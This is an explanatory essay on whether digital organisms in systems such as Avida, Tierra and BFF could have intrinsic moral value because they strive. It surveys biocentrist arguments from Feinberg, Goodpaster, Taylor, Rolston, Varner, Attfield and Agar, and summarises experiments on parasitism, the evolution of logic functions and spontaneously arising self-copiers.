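# Could Computational Lifeforms Have Intrinsic Moral Value Because They Strive? Conation and the Natural–Artificial Distinction

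## What are computational lifeforms, and what would it mean for one to matter for its own sake?

A computational lifeform is a life-like system that runs as a process on a computer. The most common kind is the *digital organism*, a program that copies itself and can mutate and evolve. Researchers have used digital organisms since the early 1990s, mostly to study evolution. The question of whether such a program could have moral standing comes from environmental ethics. Some philosophers in that field hold that a living thing matters for its own sake because it strives to keep itself going, whether or not it feels anything. If striving is what makes a living thing matter, a program that strives might also matter for its own sake.

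Avida, a research platform that dates from 1993, provides a simple example. One of its standard organisms is a string of 15 instructions drawn from a set of 26. It runs on its own virtual processor, which has three registers and two stacks for holding numbers, and markers that track where in memory the program is reading and writing. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) explains the steps the string must carry out, in order, to reproduce. It sets aside memory for an offspring, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then splits off the copy, which starts to run.

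Avida's designers deliberately made copying error-prone. In experiments by LaBar and colleagues, about one division in ten altered an instruction. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) that most mutations in Avida are harmful or make no difference, but a small fraction help the offspring reproduce.

The programs compete for memory and for processor time, which Lenski and colleagues call energy. Each unit of energy lets a program execute one instruction, so a program without any can do nothing. Every organism receives energy in proportion to the length of its genome, and it can gain more by reading numbers from its environment and outputting the correct result of a logical operation on them. The researchers choose which operations are rewarded, but programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring without the researchers selecting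 them. A computer virus also copies itself, but unlike digital organisms, it needs human intervention to mutate and evolve.

Charles Ofria wrote most of Avida's common ancestors by hand, but an ancestor does not need a human author. LaBar and colleagues generated three billion random strings of instructions and found 170 that could copy themselves.

### Models of life and examples of life

Digital organisms belong to the field of artificial life. Its founder, the computer scientist Christopher Langton, wanted to study life as it could be in any possible setting, whereas biology has only life on Earth to study. Bedau (2003), in *Artificial life*, divides the field by medium. "Soft" artificial life uses software, "hard" artificial life uses robots and other hardware, and "wet" artificial life uses biochemical substances, with the main goal of making an artificial cell. Computational lifeforms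 are the soft kind, but much of the ethical writing about artificial life concerns synthetic biology, in which researchers redesign living cells or try to build new ones. An argument about an engineered bacterium does not automatically apply to a program, because nobody doubts that the bacterium is alive.

Whether software can be alive is disputed. Some people who write artificial-life programs want only to model living things, as a meteorologist models a storm. Others want to make living things. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, calls these aims weak and strong artificial life, and distinguishes them from the bolder claim that programming a computer in the right way is enough to create an organism. Langton held that view. He hoped for computer models so lifelike that they would stop being mere models and "become examples of life themselves". The cognitive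 scientist Stevan Harnad replied that such programs are not alive, just as a virtual furnace is not hot.

A simulated furnace doesn't warm anyone, but a computer that simulates a calculation performs it. Evolution seems more like the calculation. It requires inheritance, variation and differences in reproductive success. An Avida population has all three, which is why LaBar and colleagues call it an instance of evolution by natural selection. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the programs' world is simulated, but the programs themselves are real because they are physical.

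Real evolution is not the same as life. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) proposes requirements for a living being in any medium. It must continually produce and maintain itself. It must have agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals it has set autonomously, which at minimum are building and preserving itself. It must also adapt to changing circumstances, and for a whole living system this adaptation must be open-ended. No virtual system yet meets all the requirements, though Stepney thinks some are arguably alive in part. Stepney assumes that virtual life is possible and acknowledges that this is still disputed.

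Stepney's requirements for life include a drive towards self-preservation, so deciding whether a program is alive involves deciding whether it strives. But the moral question can be answered without deciding whether the program is alive. A system that fell short of full life, for example because its evolution always stopped producing novelty, might still be directed towards its own continuation, which is what matters morally on the view at issue.

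### Value, standing and striving

Suppose someone deletes an Avida population halfway through an experiment. A biologist loses data, which has *instrumental value*, meaning that it is valuable because it serves a further end. *Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. If the organisms had it, deleting them could be regrettable even if the biologist had finished with them. Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, attributes to animals, and to living things generally, an intrinsic value that does not derive from the ways they serve human welfare.

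*Moral considerability*, which some authors call inherent worth, is a more specific idea. A thing has it if its own interests must count in moral decisions. A person may think a cave painting valuable for its own sake without thinking it has interests. To have interests, a thing needs *a good of its own*, a state of affairs in which things go well for the thing itself, whatever others want from it. A being's interests may count morally and still be outweighed in nearly every conflict with other beings.

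Philosophers disagree about what gives something this standing. *Sentientism* is the view that only beings with *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, have it. *Biocentrism* extends it to every living thing, including plants and bacteria, which probably feel nothing. Biocentrists therefore need to base this standing on some feature other than feeling. A common choice is *conation*, a thing's inner directedness towards preserving itself, growing or reproducing, with or without awareness.

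The phrase "with or without awareness" makes this meaning of conation wider than an older one. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, credited many of the higher animals with "appetites, conative urges, and rudimentary purposes" and held that their welfare consists in satisfying these. *Joel Feinberg (1926-2004) on Animal Rights* (2008) reproduces the passage from his 1974 essay *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. In the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan likewise lists conative capacities, along with sensory and cognitive ones, as part of the mental life that some animals share with us. Conation in this older sense requires a mind, so a digital organism without one could not have it. Only if we use the wider meaning, which also covers seedlings, is it an open question whether such an organism could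 matter because it strives.

The wider meaning has a precedent in the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who used the Latin word *conatus*, or striving. In the third part of the *Ethics*, he asserts that each thing, as far as its own power allows, "strives to persevere in its being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* sets out the proof. Spinoza takes it as self-evident that only an external cause can destroy a thing. He infers that things able to destroy one another cannot be in the same subject, so nothing contains what could destroy it. He adds that particular things express God's power in a determinate way, which gives each of them some power to act. From these claims he concludes that each thing strives to persist. This final step is a large one, because a thing that contains nothing to destroy it might merely last, as a pebble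 does, without exerting itself.

Spinoza thought that everything strives, even a pebble. Viljanen, in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, stresses that striving is for Spinoza the innermost essence of all things, including human beings. Hübner and Steinberg (2025), in *Striving*, describe the doctrine as the metaphysical basis of Spinoza's ethical project. But if everything strives, striving cannot distinguish living things from the rest. A digital organism would strive on Spinoza's terms, and so would a spreadsheet. Biocentrists who speak of conation today want a property that an oak has and a pebble lacks. It is difficult to define that property without either including spreadsheets or excluding programs merely because they are programs.

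### The argument and its critics

The case for the moral standing of computational lifeforms has three premises:

1. Conation is enough for moral considerability, even in a thing that feels nothing.
2. Some computational lifeforms could have conation.
3. Being artificial does not cancel the standing that conation gives.

If all of them are true, some computational lifeforms could be morally considerable. This is a claim about possibility, so a person could accept it and still think that no program so far, including those in Avida, strives.

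The premise about artificiality is redundant if we read "enough" strictly, because conation would then suffice for moral standing wherever it came from. The premise is still worth stating separately because biocentrists developed their position with wild plants and animals in mind. Someone may readily agree that a nettle's striving gives it a claim on us, yet hesitate to say the same of something engineers made last week. That hesitation may show that they valued something in the nettle besides its striving.

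Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, come closest to stating the whole argument. They survey the ways in which things other than humans might be intrinsically valuable, with separate entries for natural and artificial things in nearly every case. They define conation as "an innate inclination to continue to exist, expand, and enhance oneself", and credit the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor with the claim that all living organisms have it. Their entry on artificial life includes Link's (2013) suggestion that artificiality may be irrelevant if the value of life derives from conation. They observe that researchers have built computational "lifeforms" whose behaviour is comparable to that of natural life, and write that such lifeforms could conceivably have comparable conation and could therefore be intrinsically valuable. They leave it to future research to determine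 whether any particular lifeform does.

The passage is only a few sentences long and contains no argument that a program can strive. Its only evidence is a resemblance in behaviour, which a sceptic can accept while still denying that programs strive, since a good puppet also behaves like something alive. Elsewhere in the survey, Owe and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that artificial organisms might value their own lives, as the philosopher Holmes Rolston believes natural organisms do. They say they know of no earlier work on this idea, and they don't try to fill the gap themselves. They also warn that they use "natural" and "artificial" colloquially, as a convenient way to organise the survey.

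Sentientists deny that conation is enough for something to matter for its own sake. They can accept that a digital organism strives, and that it is in some sense alive, but still see no reason to consider its interests, because it doesn't experience anything. Some environmental philosophers also criticize conation-based ethics. Owe and colleagues cite Rolston and J. Baird Callicott, who find it too individualistic, and David Schmidtz, who thinks it overlooks important differences between simple and advanced lifeforms. These objections are milder than the sentientists' because they concern how much of an ethic can rest on conation, and someone could raise them while still giving some weight to a single organism's striving.

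A different group denies that a program could strive. It includes Harnad, with his furnace example, and the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. As Stepney reports, Rosen held that the causes that produce an organism's parts lie within the organism, while those that produce a machine's parts lie outside it, and that running software is a machine. Olson raises a more basic worry, that people who claim to have made a living thing inside a computer have not said which thing it is. It might be an abstract pattern of information, an electrical process, or a piece of the hardware, and until somebody says which, it is hard to know what is supposed to be striving. Others may suspect that the goals exist only in the observer's description, partly because of the field's own vocabulary. In a handbook chapter also called *Artificial Life*, for example, Bedau writes casually of the "well being" of the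 simple agents in such models. A biocentrist could accept all of these objections and still hold that nettles matter for their own sake.

The remaining critics may accept that striving gives moral standing, and even that a program could strive, but they hold that origins matter. If life has value only when it is wild, free of human interference, then artificial life has none, however vigorously it strives. Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, argue against one way origins could matter. They accept that it may be uncertain what functions, if any, artificial life forms have, but argue that this uncertainty is irrelevant to moral status.

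## Why would striving without feeling give anything moral standing?

The case for computational lifeforms assumes that conation is enough for moral considerability, even without feeling. Philosophers have debated this assumption since the 1970s, mostly in relation to plants. The debate began with an essay against the view that plants have interests.

### Feinberg's conative criterion

In his 1974 essay, where he credits higher animals with conative urges, Feinberg asked what sorts of beings can have rights. Babies can have them, he noted, even though they cannot claim them, because a lawyer or trustee can act on their behalf. The same arrangement works for a dog that inherits money. But Feinberg thought a representative can act for a client only if the client has interests to represent. A right-holder must also be able to benefit from what others owe it, which again requires interests. He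 concluded that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests, and he called this the interest principle.

The Taj Mahal fails this test. People may have a duty to maintain it, but they maintain it for the sake of a nation's pride or of art lovers, never for the building's own welfare. Feinberg suspected that mere things have no good of their own because they have no "conative life". His list of what makes up such a life runs from conscious wishes and hopes, through urges and unconscious drives, to "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". He wrote that interests must somehow be compounded out of conations, so a thing without conations has no interests.

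An oak has a direction of growth, so it has a conative life according to the last items on the list. A few pages later, however, Feinberg leaves plants out. He grants that trees are not mere things like rocks, and that Aristotle and Aquinas credited them with natural ends. But he now holds that interests consist of desires and aims, which presuppose something like belief. A creature that wants a thing must take it to have some attractive feature, or expect it to lead to something else. Feinberg imagines a creature that came into existence already "wound up" to pursue some end, and refuses to call its propensity a desire.

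The essay therefore contains two criteria. Oaks meet the wide one, in the list, but not the narrow one, which requires beliefs. Feinberg doesn't explain why growth and latent tendencies stop counting under the narrow criterion. The difference also matters for digital organisms, since a program that starts to copy itself as soon as it runs is a good example of something set up to pursue an end.

Feinberg distrusts our ordinary talk about what plants need because "A needs X" can mean either that X is necessary for one of A's goals or functions, or that A would be harmed without X. A car needs petrol only in the first sense, since an empty tank doesn't harm the car. Feinberg says the same of a tree's need for water, on the grounds that human interests assign plants their functions. This is the weakest part of his case. Human interests may give a hedge its function, but roots took in water long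 before people existed.

Feinberg has a better argument about the word "flourishing". A gardener who pinches off dead flowers before they set seed gets more blossom, and people say that the bush is flourishing, although the gardener has frustrated its own propensity to produce seeds. Feinberg concludes that our interest in the bush is what thrives. The example shows that people sometimes use the word this way, but it also depends on a fact about what the bush tends towards independently of the gardener, and biocentrists need facts of this sort. Feinberg has to dismiss talk of flourishing weeds as irony or animistic metaphor. Kallhoff (2022), in *Plants in Ethics*, treats flourishing as real in plants, an overall condition that they achieve through strategies that include their reactions to stress. Kallhoff also rejects the assumption that only beings akin to persons belong to the moral universe.

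### Being alive as the criterion

The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster answered Feinberg in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978). He first separated several questions that Feinberg had mixed together by focusing on rights. A being might deserve moral consideration without having rights, and saying that it deserves consideration doesn't settle how much. Goodpaster accepted that only a being that can benefit or be harmed is a candidate for consideration, but he thought trees meet this condition. Someone could defend a tree's need for sun and water against a plan to pave over its roots, and these would be the tree's own needs. He concluded that being alive is the only criterion that isn't arbitrary.

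Goodpaster questioned whether moral standing requires sentience. He pointed out that pain and pleasure help animals notice and avoid threats to their lives. This suggested to him that feeling serves something more basic, although he admitted that it proved nothing. He was right to be cautious, since feeling may have evolved because it helped animals survive and may still be what makes their survival worth caring about.

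Goodpaster borrowed his account of living systems from the philosopher Kenneth Sayre. On this account, a living system stays highly ordered by using metabolic processes to accumulate energy, and it keeps in balance with its environment through feedback. The account doesn't mention cells or carbon, but software may still have difficulty meeting its metabolism requirement.

### Having an interest and taking an interest

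Much of the disagreement between Feinberg and his critics comes from an ambiguity in the word "interest". A smoker takes an interest in cigarettes, which is a fact about their mind. They also have an interest in quitting, which is a fact about their welfare and holds even if they never want to quit. Biocentrists say that a maple tree takes no interest in anything but has an interest in water.

The smoker's case alone does not establish this, because we might explain the smoker's interest in quitting by what they would want if they understood the risks better. The American philosopher Gary Varner looked for cases that resist this explanation in his 1998 book *In Nature's Interests?*. Sailors needed vitamin C to avoid scurvy long before anyone had a concept of it, but an informed sailor would presumably have wanted some, so the explanation still works. It works less well for a cat at risk of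 a viral infection. A cat that understood viruses would be a very different animal, yet the infection is bad for the actual cat. Varner inferred that some interests are biological and don't depend on desires, even hypothetical ones. A sentientist will answer that the infection is bad because the cat will feel ill.

Varner defined biological interests precisely. An organism has a biological interest in whatever is the biological function of one of its organs or subsystems. An effect counts as the function of a part if it meets two conditions:

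- The organism's having the part produces the effect.
- The organism has the part because that effect was adaptive for its ancestors.

On this etiological account, a part's function depends on why selection favoured it in the past. A maple's roots take up water, and the maple has roots because taking up water helped earlier maples survive and reproduce. It therefore has a biological interest in taking up water. Because biological interests depend on ancestry, an exact copy of the maple that came into existence by chance would have none, at least until selection had acted on its descendants.

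The British philosopher Robin Attfield defends a simpler route to the same conclusion. In *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, he replies to Frederik Kaufman, who held that only things that can have preferences can have interests. Attfield argues that the capacity for preferences is sufficient for having interests but not necessary, and that the capacity for health is also sufficient. He concludes that a human being's good, too, involves more than mental states and the things they are about.

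Many philosophers who reject biocentrism would agree with him about people. John Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* compares two men, Sam and Sham, whose lives are the same except that Sham's wife is unfaithful and he will never find out. Sam still seems to have the better life, even if Sham could truthfully say that he wouldn't care. But Basl adds that an authentic life benefits only beings that can understand authenticity. If so, part of a person's welfare lies outside the mind, but only a being with a mind could have that kind of welfare.

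This is a serious difficulty for any argument that moves from people to plants. The smoker, the sailors, the cat and Sham all have minds, so their cases show that a creature's good can extend beyond what it wants, but not that a thing with no wants has a good. Biocentrists can best extend the argument to things without minds by appealing to health, which, unlike authenticity, doesn't seem to require any understanding. Basl calls the kind of interest at stake a *teleo interest*, which an entity has because of its goal-directed organisation, whereas a psychological interest depends on its mental capacities.

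### Taylor's steps from a good to a duty

Paul Taylor developed the most fully worked-out biocentric theory. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) sets out its three parts: a moral attitude that he calls respect for nature, a system of beliefs that supports the attitude, and rules for treating wild living things. He expanded this account into a book, *Respect for Nature*, in 1986.

Taylor's central idea is that every organism is a *teleological centre of life*. Its internal processes and outward behaviour work together to keep it alive and let it develop and reproduce. Taylor describes living things as "unified systems of organized activity" that seek their own good. For a plant or a simple animal, that good is the full development of its biological powers. The organism need not be aware of any of this, so we can act against a tree's good even though the tree doesn't mind.

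We can write the argument as a series of steps:

1. Every living organism is a teleological centre of life.
2. A teleological centre of life has a good of its own, so people can benefit it or harm it.
3. A rational and well-informed person will accept the *biocentric outlook*, a set of beliefs about nature and our place in it.
4. Anyone who accepts the biocentric outlook has good reason to adopt the attitude of respect for nature.
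5. To adopt that attitude is to regard each wild organism as having inherent worth, which means that its good deserves moral consideration and that people should protect it for the organism's own sake.
6. Therefore a rational and well-informed person has good reason to regard each wild organism as having inherent worth.

The first two steps describe organisms and contain no claim about what anyone should do. Taylor acknowledged that a person could, without contradiction, grant that a tree has a good of its own but deny any duty to protect it. The move from what is good for an organism to the claim that we ought to care about it comes in step 4, where beliefs about nature are supposed to support a moral attitude.

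The argument therefore depends on the biocentric outlook, which consists of four beliefs: that humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species, that all species depend on one another, that each organism is a teleological centre of life that pursues its good in its own way, and that humans are not inherently superior to other living things. Taylor presented the fourth belief as a result of the other three, but Anderson points out in *Species Equality and Moral Theory* that Taylor insisted this was not a valid deduction. He claimed only that someone who accepts the first three will find it unreasonable to believe in human superiority.

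Step 4 is similarly loose. A logger might agree that people and spruces share ancestors, that people depend on forests, and that a spruce works to stay alive, and still feel no obligation to any spruce. Taylor could say that the logger's attitude fits badly with these beliefs, but not that the logger has made a logical mistake. He didn't try to show such a mistake when he replied to Gene Spitler, a critic who had claimed that it is factually wrong to say organisms pursue their own good, and that nobody could really adopt the outlook. In *In Defense of Biocentrism*, Taylor (1983) argues that the outlook is possible and reasonable, which leaves room for other reasonable outlooks.

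The first two of Taylor's supporting beliefs concern common membership and mutual dependence in the living community on Earth, rather than striving. A program could be a teleological centre and still have no place in that community. The theory's rules apply to wild organisms, although a teaching outline, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, puts a question mark after "wild". Anyone extending the theory to computational lifeforms would have to show that the third belief, about teleological centres, can support respect without much help from the first two.

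### Rolston on organisms as valuing systems

Taylor admits a gap between an organism's good and our duties and tries to bridge it. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston denies that there is much of a gap. *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* (Rolston, 1994) starts from the human ability to value things and then turns to animals. A mother free-tailed bat leaves a Texas cave in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour, and finds her way back to nurse her pup. She values the insects and the pup whether or not any human is there.

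Plants do less, but Rolston thinks they do enough to count as valuers. They repair injuries, make toxins against grazing animals and reject incompatible grafts. DNA carries the information that directs all this, and Rolston calls it a "normative set" because it distinguishes what is from what ought to be. A tree in a drought falls short of the state its genes direct it towards and tries to recover that state, from which Rolston infers that the tree values it. In Metanexus' *Selfish Genes and Inclusive Values*, he explains that a valuer can be something able to feel value, as only higher organisms are, or to defend it, as every organism is. He says that things matter *for* a plant even though they do not matter *to* it.

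Peter Singer, the best-known sentientist, holds that with a plant there is nothing to take into account. Rolston answers by adapting a test that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Moore argued that if we can sensibly ask whether something with a certain property is good, then that property isn't the same thing as goodness. Rolston asks whether the sunshine that benefits a tree is valuable to the tree. He finds the question hardly coherent and concludes that facts about benefit are already facts about value. He says philosophers who place all value in experience commit a "subjectivist fallacy".

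He is right that the question sounds odd, but only because "benefits the tree" and "is valuable to the tree" mean nearly the same thing. We can still sensibly ask whether the fact that sunshine benefits the tree gives anyone a reason to make sure the tree gets it. People with weeds in their gardens can agree that sunshine benefits the weeds and, without any confusion, deny that they have a reason to provide it. Rolston himself quotes a warning from Attfield, a fellow biocentrist, that trees could have needs and a good of their own without having value of their own. The idea of a normative set has a similar problem. A genome may set a standard that a plant can fail to meet, but a recipe also does this for a cake without giving anyone obligations to the cake.

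One could avoid these problems by saying that people confer value on trees. J. Baird Callicott, who takes this position, holds that value needs a conscious valuer, but that a valuer can value a sequoia for what it is in itself. Rolston objects that such value comes to the tree from outside, so calling it intrinsic is misleading. Whether or not he is right, Callicott's view gives striving no special role, because people also value non-striving things for their own sake, such as the coloured bands of rock in the Grand Canyon.

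Rolston's account also makes it unclear whose good an organism's striving serves. He thinks the genetic set belongs to the species as much as to the individual. A female grizzly does not bear cubs to be healthy herself, and reproduction may drain her energy and put her at risk. If he is right, a tendency to reproduce is weak evidence that things can go well or badly for the individual. This could weaken the case for digital organisms' moral standing, because copying themselves is the most obvious thing they do.

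### Agar's simple preferences

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, starts from the common view that human goals and preferences matter. In *Life's Intrinsic Value* (2001), he tries to connect this view with biology by using biology to work out what a goal is, and then asking which living things have goals. He concludes that anything alive is intrinsically valuable, even bacteriophage T4, a virus that infects bacteria.

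Chapter headings in *Life's intrinsic value* refer to the "representationally alive" and to their "biopreferences". Roughly, an organism is alive in this sense if it has inner states that stand for its goals and help to produce its movements. For example, when a bacterium swims towards sugar, chemical signals inside it track whether the concentration is rising and change how it swims. In a very simple way, these signals play part of the role that a desire for food plays in a person. In a summary that Agar liked, Michael Livermore, host of the Free Range Podcast (2022), described the book to him as an ethic based on the biopreferences of individual organisms, which we can infer from their behaviour, structure and evolutionary history.

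This approach meets Feinberg's demand for wants and beliefs more directly than the others do, because it offers primitive versions of both. But the more primitive they are, the less sure we can be that they still have whatever made human preferences matter. When someone frustrates a person's plans, part of what seems bad is that the person minds. The bacterium's signals could resemble a desire in every respect that biology can describe without the bacterium minding when they are frustrated.

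On the Free Range Podcast, Agar presented the view as a conjecture. He would take back some of the later chapters, where he had felt obliged to address the big practical issues, but he still thinks that merely living things count and that there is a moral difference between living moss and a slab of concrete. He also complained that philosophers who frame the question in terms of sentience and personhood assume from the start that moss counts for nothing. That is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't explain what moss has that gives it value.

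### Does "good for" ever become "ought"?

The arguments so far all assume that some things are good for a mindless organism. A critic can accept this and say that it means very little. Oil is good for an engine if the engine is to run, and water is good for a maple if the maple is to grow, but neither statement implies that the engine should run or that the maple should grow. Connie Rosati and Jeff Behrends have both written about whether "good for" names a single relation or several. If there are several, then "quitting is good for the smoker" could be about welfare while "water is good for the maple" is only about what helps it towards an end. Biocentrists could then be right about what helps a maple grow but wrong to think that it has a welfare.

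Biocentrists usually reply that the engine's end belongs to its users, whereas the maple's end is its own. They use the same contrast to exclude machines, so it is crucial for computational lifeforms. The contrast shows that the maple's end doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, because water could still be good for the maple only relative to that end.

Attfield's appeal to health is a better argument, and biocentrists can defend it. A doctor can conclude that a tumour is bad for a patient without asking what the patient is aiming at. If ill health in itself makes a person worse off, it is hard to see why disease doesn't make a maple worse off too. A critic who disagrees must say either that illness harms people only because they care about its effects, or that health, like authenticity in Basl's example, benefits only creatures with minds. Both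 positions are consistent, but the first has the awkward implication that people who are truly indifferent to their health lose nothing when they lose it, and the second needs an explanation of why having a mind makes the difference.

Biocentrists have more trouble explaining why anyone must take a maple's welfare into account, even if it has one. The corresponding question hardly arises for pain, since it would be strange to agree that a dog is in agony and then ask what is bad about it. Taylor answers the question about the maple by appealing to an attitude that the facts are supposed to support, Agar by drawing an analogy to human preferences, and Rolston by treating benefit as already a value. A person could reject all three answers without contradiction or ignorance of biology. Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* assumes for the sake of argument that a thing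 can have a welfare without consciousness, and still argues that the teleo interests of current machines are irrelevant to our moral decisions. His later book goes further and argues that biocentrism is false, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Death of the Ethic of Life*.

### What a thing must have to qualify

A wild oak meets every biocentrist's condition for moral standing, so for the oak it matters little which condition is correct. A program might meet one condition and fail another, so its standing could depend on which is correct. Biocentrists also differ on what meeting their condition confers, from intrinsic value to the bare possibility of having rights.

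| Author | What a thing must have | What it then has |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Desires or aims, together with at least rudimentary beliefs | Interests, and so the possibility of rights |
| Goodpaster | Life, understood as a highly ordered state that the thing maintains through metabolism and feedback | Moral considerability |
| Taylor | Internal processes and behaviour that all work towards its own preservation and development; the argument also assumes a wild organism in the Earth's community of life | Inherent worth, for anyone who adopts respect for nature |
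| Rolston | Inherited information that sets a standard for its condition, and the ability to defend that condition | Intrinsic value, with no need for a human valuer |
| Varner | Parts that it has because their effects were adaptive for its ancestors | Biological interests, which count morally |
| Attfield | The capacity to be healthy or unhealthy | Interests and moral considerability |
| Agar | Inner states that represent goals and guide its movements | Intrinsic value |

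## What have computational lifeforms been observed to do?

Some digital organisms have driven rivals to extinction. Others have evolved abilities their ancestors lacked, and some moving patterns on a grid turn away from places that would destroy them. All this looks like striving, although the goals may exist only in the observer's description. How strongly it suggests conation depends partly on where the apparent goal came from. A programmer may have written it into the code, a fitness function (a rule that gives some behaviour a reproductive advantage) may have favoured it, or it may have appeared without anyone intending it.

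### Parasites and defences in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first organism in his system, Tierra, by hand. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a program of 80 instructions that can only copy itself. It searches memory for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Then it copies itself into the block and releases the copy as a separate program.

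The programs share a memory that holds 60,000 instructions, and Tierra gives each program short turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, roughly from oldest to newest, although programs that make errors are deleted sooner. It also flips bits at random, so offspring sometimes differ from their parents. Tierra doesn't set the programs a task or score them, and a program leaves many descendants only if it copies itself well under these conditions.

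Parasites usually appeared early in a run. A single flipped bit can make the marker on the ancestor's copying routine match the marker at the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring that lack the routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite each other's memory, so a parasite can copy itself using the routine of a complete program nearby. The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with the host for space. When hosts become scarce, the parasites cannot find a routine to use and die off, and the hosts recover.

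Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the 45-instruction parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could invade them. Other hosts, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took over the parasites' processors. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the address and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, then gave way to 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. These were exploited by 27-instruction cheats, which sat between two neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

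Ray supplied the goal of replication, but nobody designed the parasitism or the defences, or told the programs to shrink. The smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. "Defence" may be too strong a word for what any single program did, because a hyper-parasite resets the processor after every reproduction without detecting whether a parasite is there. Its lineage prospered because this happened to work.

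### Logic functions in Avida

Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve, and rewarded organisms with extra energy for performing any of nine logical operations. They started each of 50 populations with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the operations. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever the digits match. Avida's only logical instruction, *nand*, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five uses of it. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, while the easiest operations doubled it.

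EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though more genetic variants arose in these populations on average. The researchers also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler operations were not rewarded, and EQU evolved in 124 of these (34%, compared with 46% in the original experiment). So EQU evolved from code that already brought the organisms energy by performing simpler operations, but no particular simpler operation was essential.

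The goal of computing EQU therefore came from the researchers' fitness function, and the goal of copying came from whoever wrote the ancestor. Nobody specified the route to EQU, which differed greatly between populations and took between 51 and 721 mutational steps.

### The life of one Avida organism

Lenski and colleagues traced the history of one population. The first organism in it to perform the operation EQU had 60 instructions and was 111 steps away from the ancestor. 45 of those steps had improved reproduction, 48 had made no difference and 18 had made it worse. One of the most harmful was a mutation in the organism's parent, which destroyed the parent's ability to perform a simpler operation and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. But when the researchers reversed this mutation in the organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer do so.

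The organism's life goes as follows:

1. Its parent copies its own genome, with one new mutation, and divides. Avida puts the offspring in a random cell, either one of the eight around the parent or the parent's own. Any organism already in that cell dies.
2. The new organism starts to run its instructions on its basic supply of energy.
3. It earns more energy by performing EQU and five of the eight simpler operations. Each of these speeds up its energy supply, but only the first time it performs it.
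4. It copies its genome. Each instruction has a 1 in 400 chance of changing. The copy as a whole has a 1 in 20 chance of losing an instruction and the same chance of gaining one.
5. It divides, and Avida places the offspring at random. If the parent survives this, it can start on another copy.
6. It dies when an offspring lands in its cell, whether a neighbour's or its own.

Many of the organism's parts depend on one another. Lenski and colleagues disabled its instructions one at a time and found that EQU required 35 of the 60. Simpler operations also required 22 of those 35, and replication required three. Most of the 35 were not in the ancestor. The ability to perform EQU lasted because selection eliminated mutants that lost it. By the end of the experiment, the most common descendant had 83 instructions and performed all nine operations.

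The organism's activity promotes copying much more than survival. Since Avida places offspring at random, the organism cannot protect itself against a neighbour's offspring, and it may kill itself each time it reproduces. It is a plausible candidate for conation if a tendency to reproduce is enough, but the case is much weaker if conation requires working to preserve oneself.

### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

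A programmer wrote the first self-copier in both Tierra and these Avida experiments. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code instead, in a "soup" of 131,072 64-byte strings. In its programming language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing or serve as data. The system repeatedly joins two randomly chosen strings, runs the result as one program, cuts it in half, and returns the halves to the soup. Each string's code can overwrite both itself and its partner as it runs. The system has no task and no fitness function.

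Self-copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected this by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. One copier was a short loop that copied a byte to the neighbouring string, moved to the next byte and repeated. The copy came out backwards but still worked, because the code was a palindrome.

To check whether these copiers had been there from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found that copiers had taken over in only three. When they planted a hand-written copier at the start, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs, so a lone copier often fails to spread. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

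Later work by some of the same researchers undermines this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears. The original system needed about 5 million programs, on average, to produce a self-copier. Drawing strings completely at random took about 29 million strings, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions. So interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find self-copiers, although self-copiers cannot spread through the soup without it.

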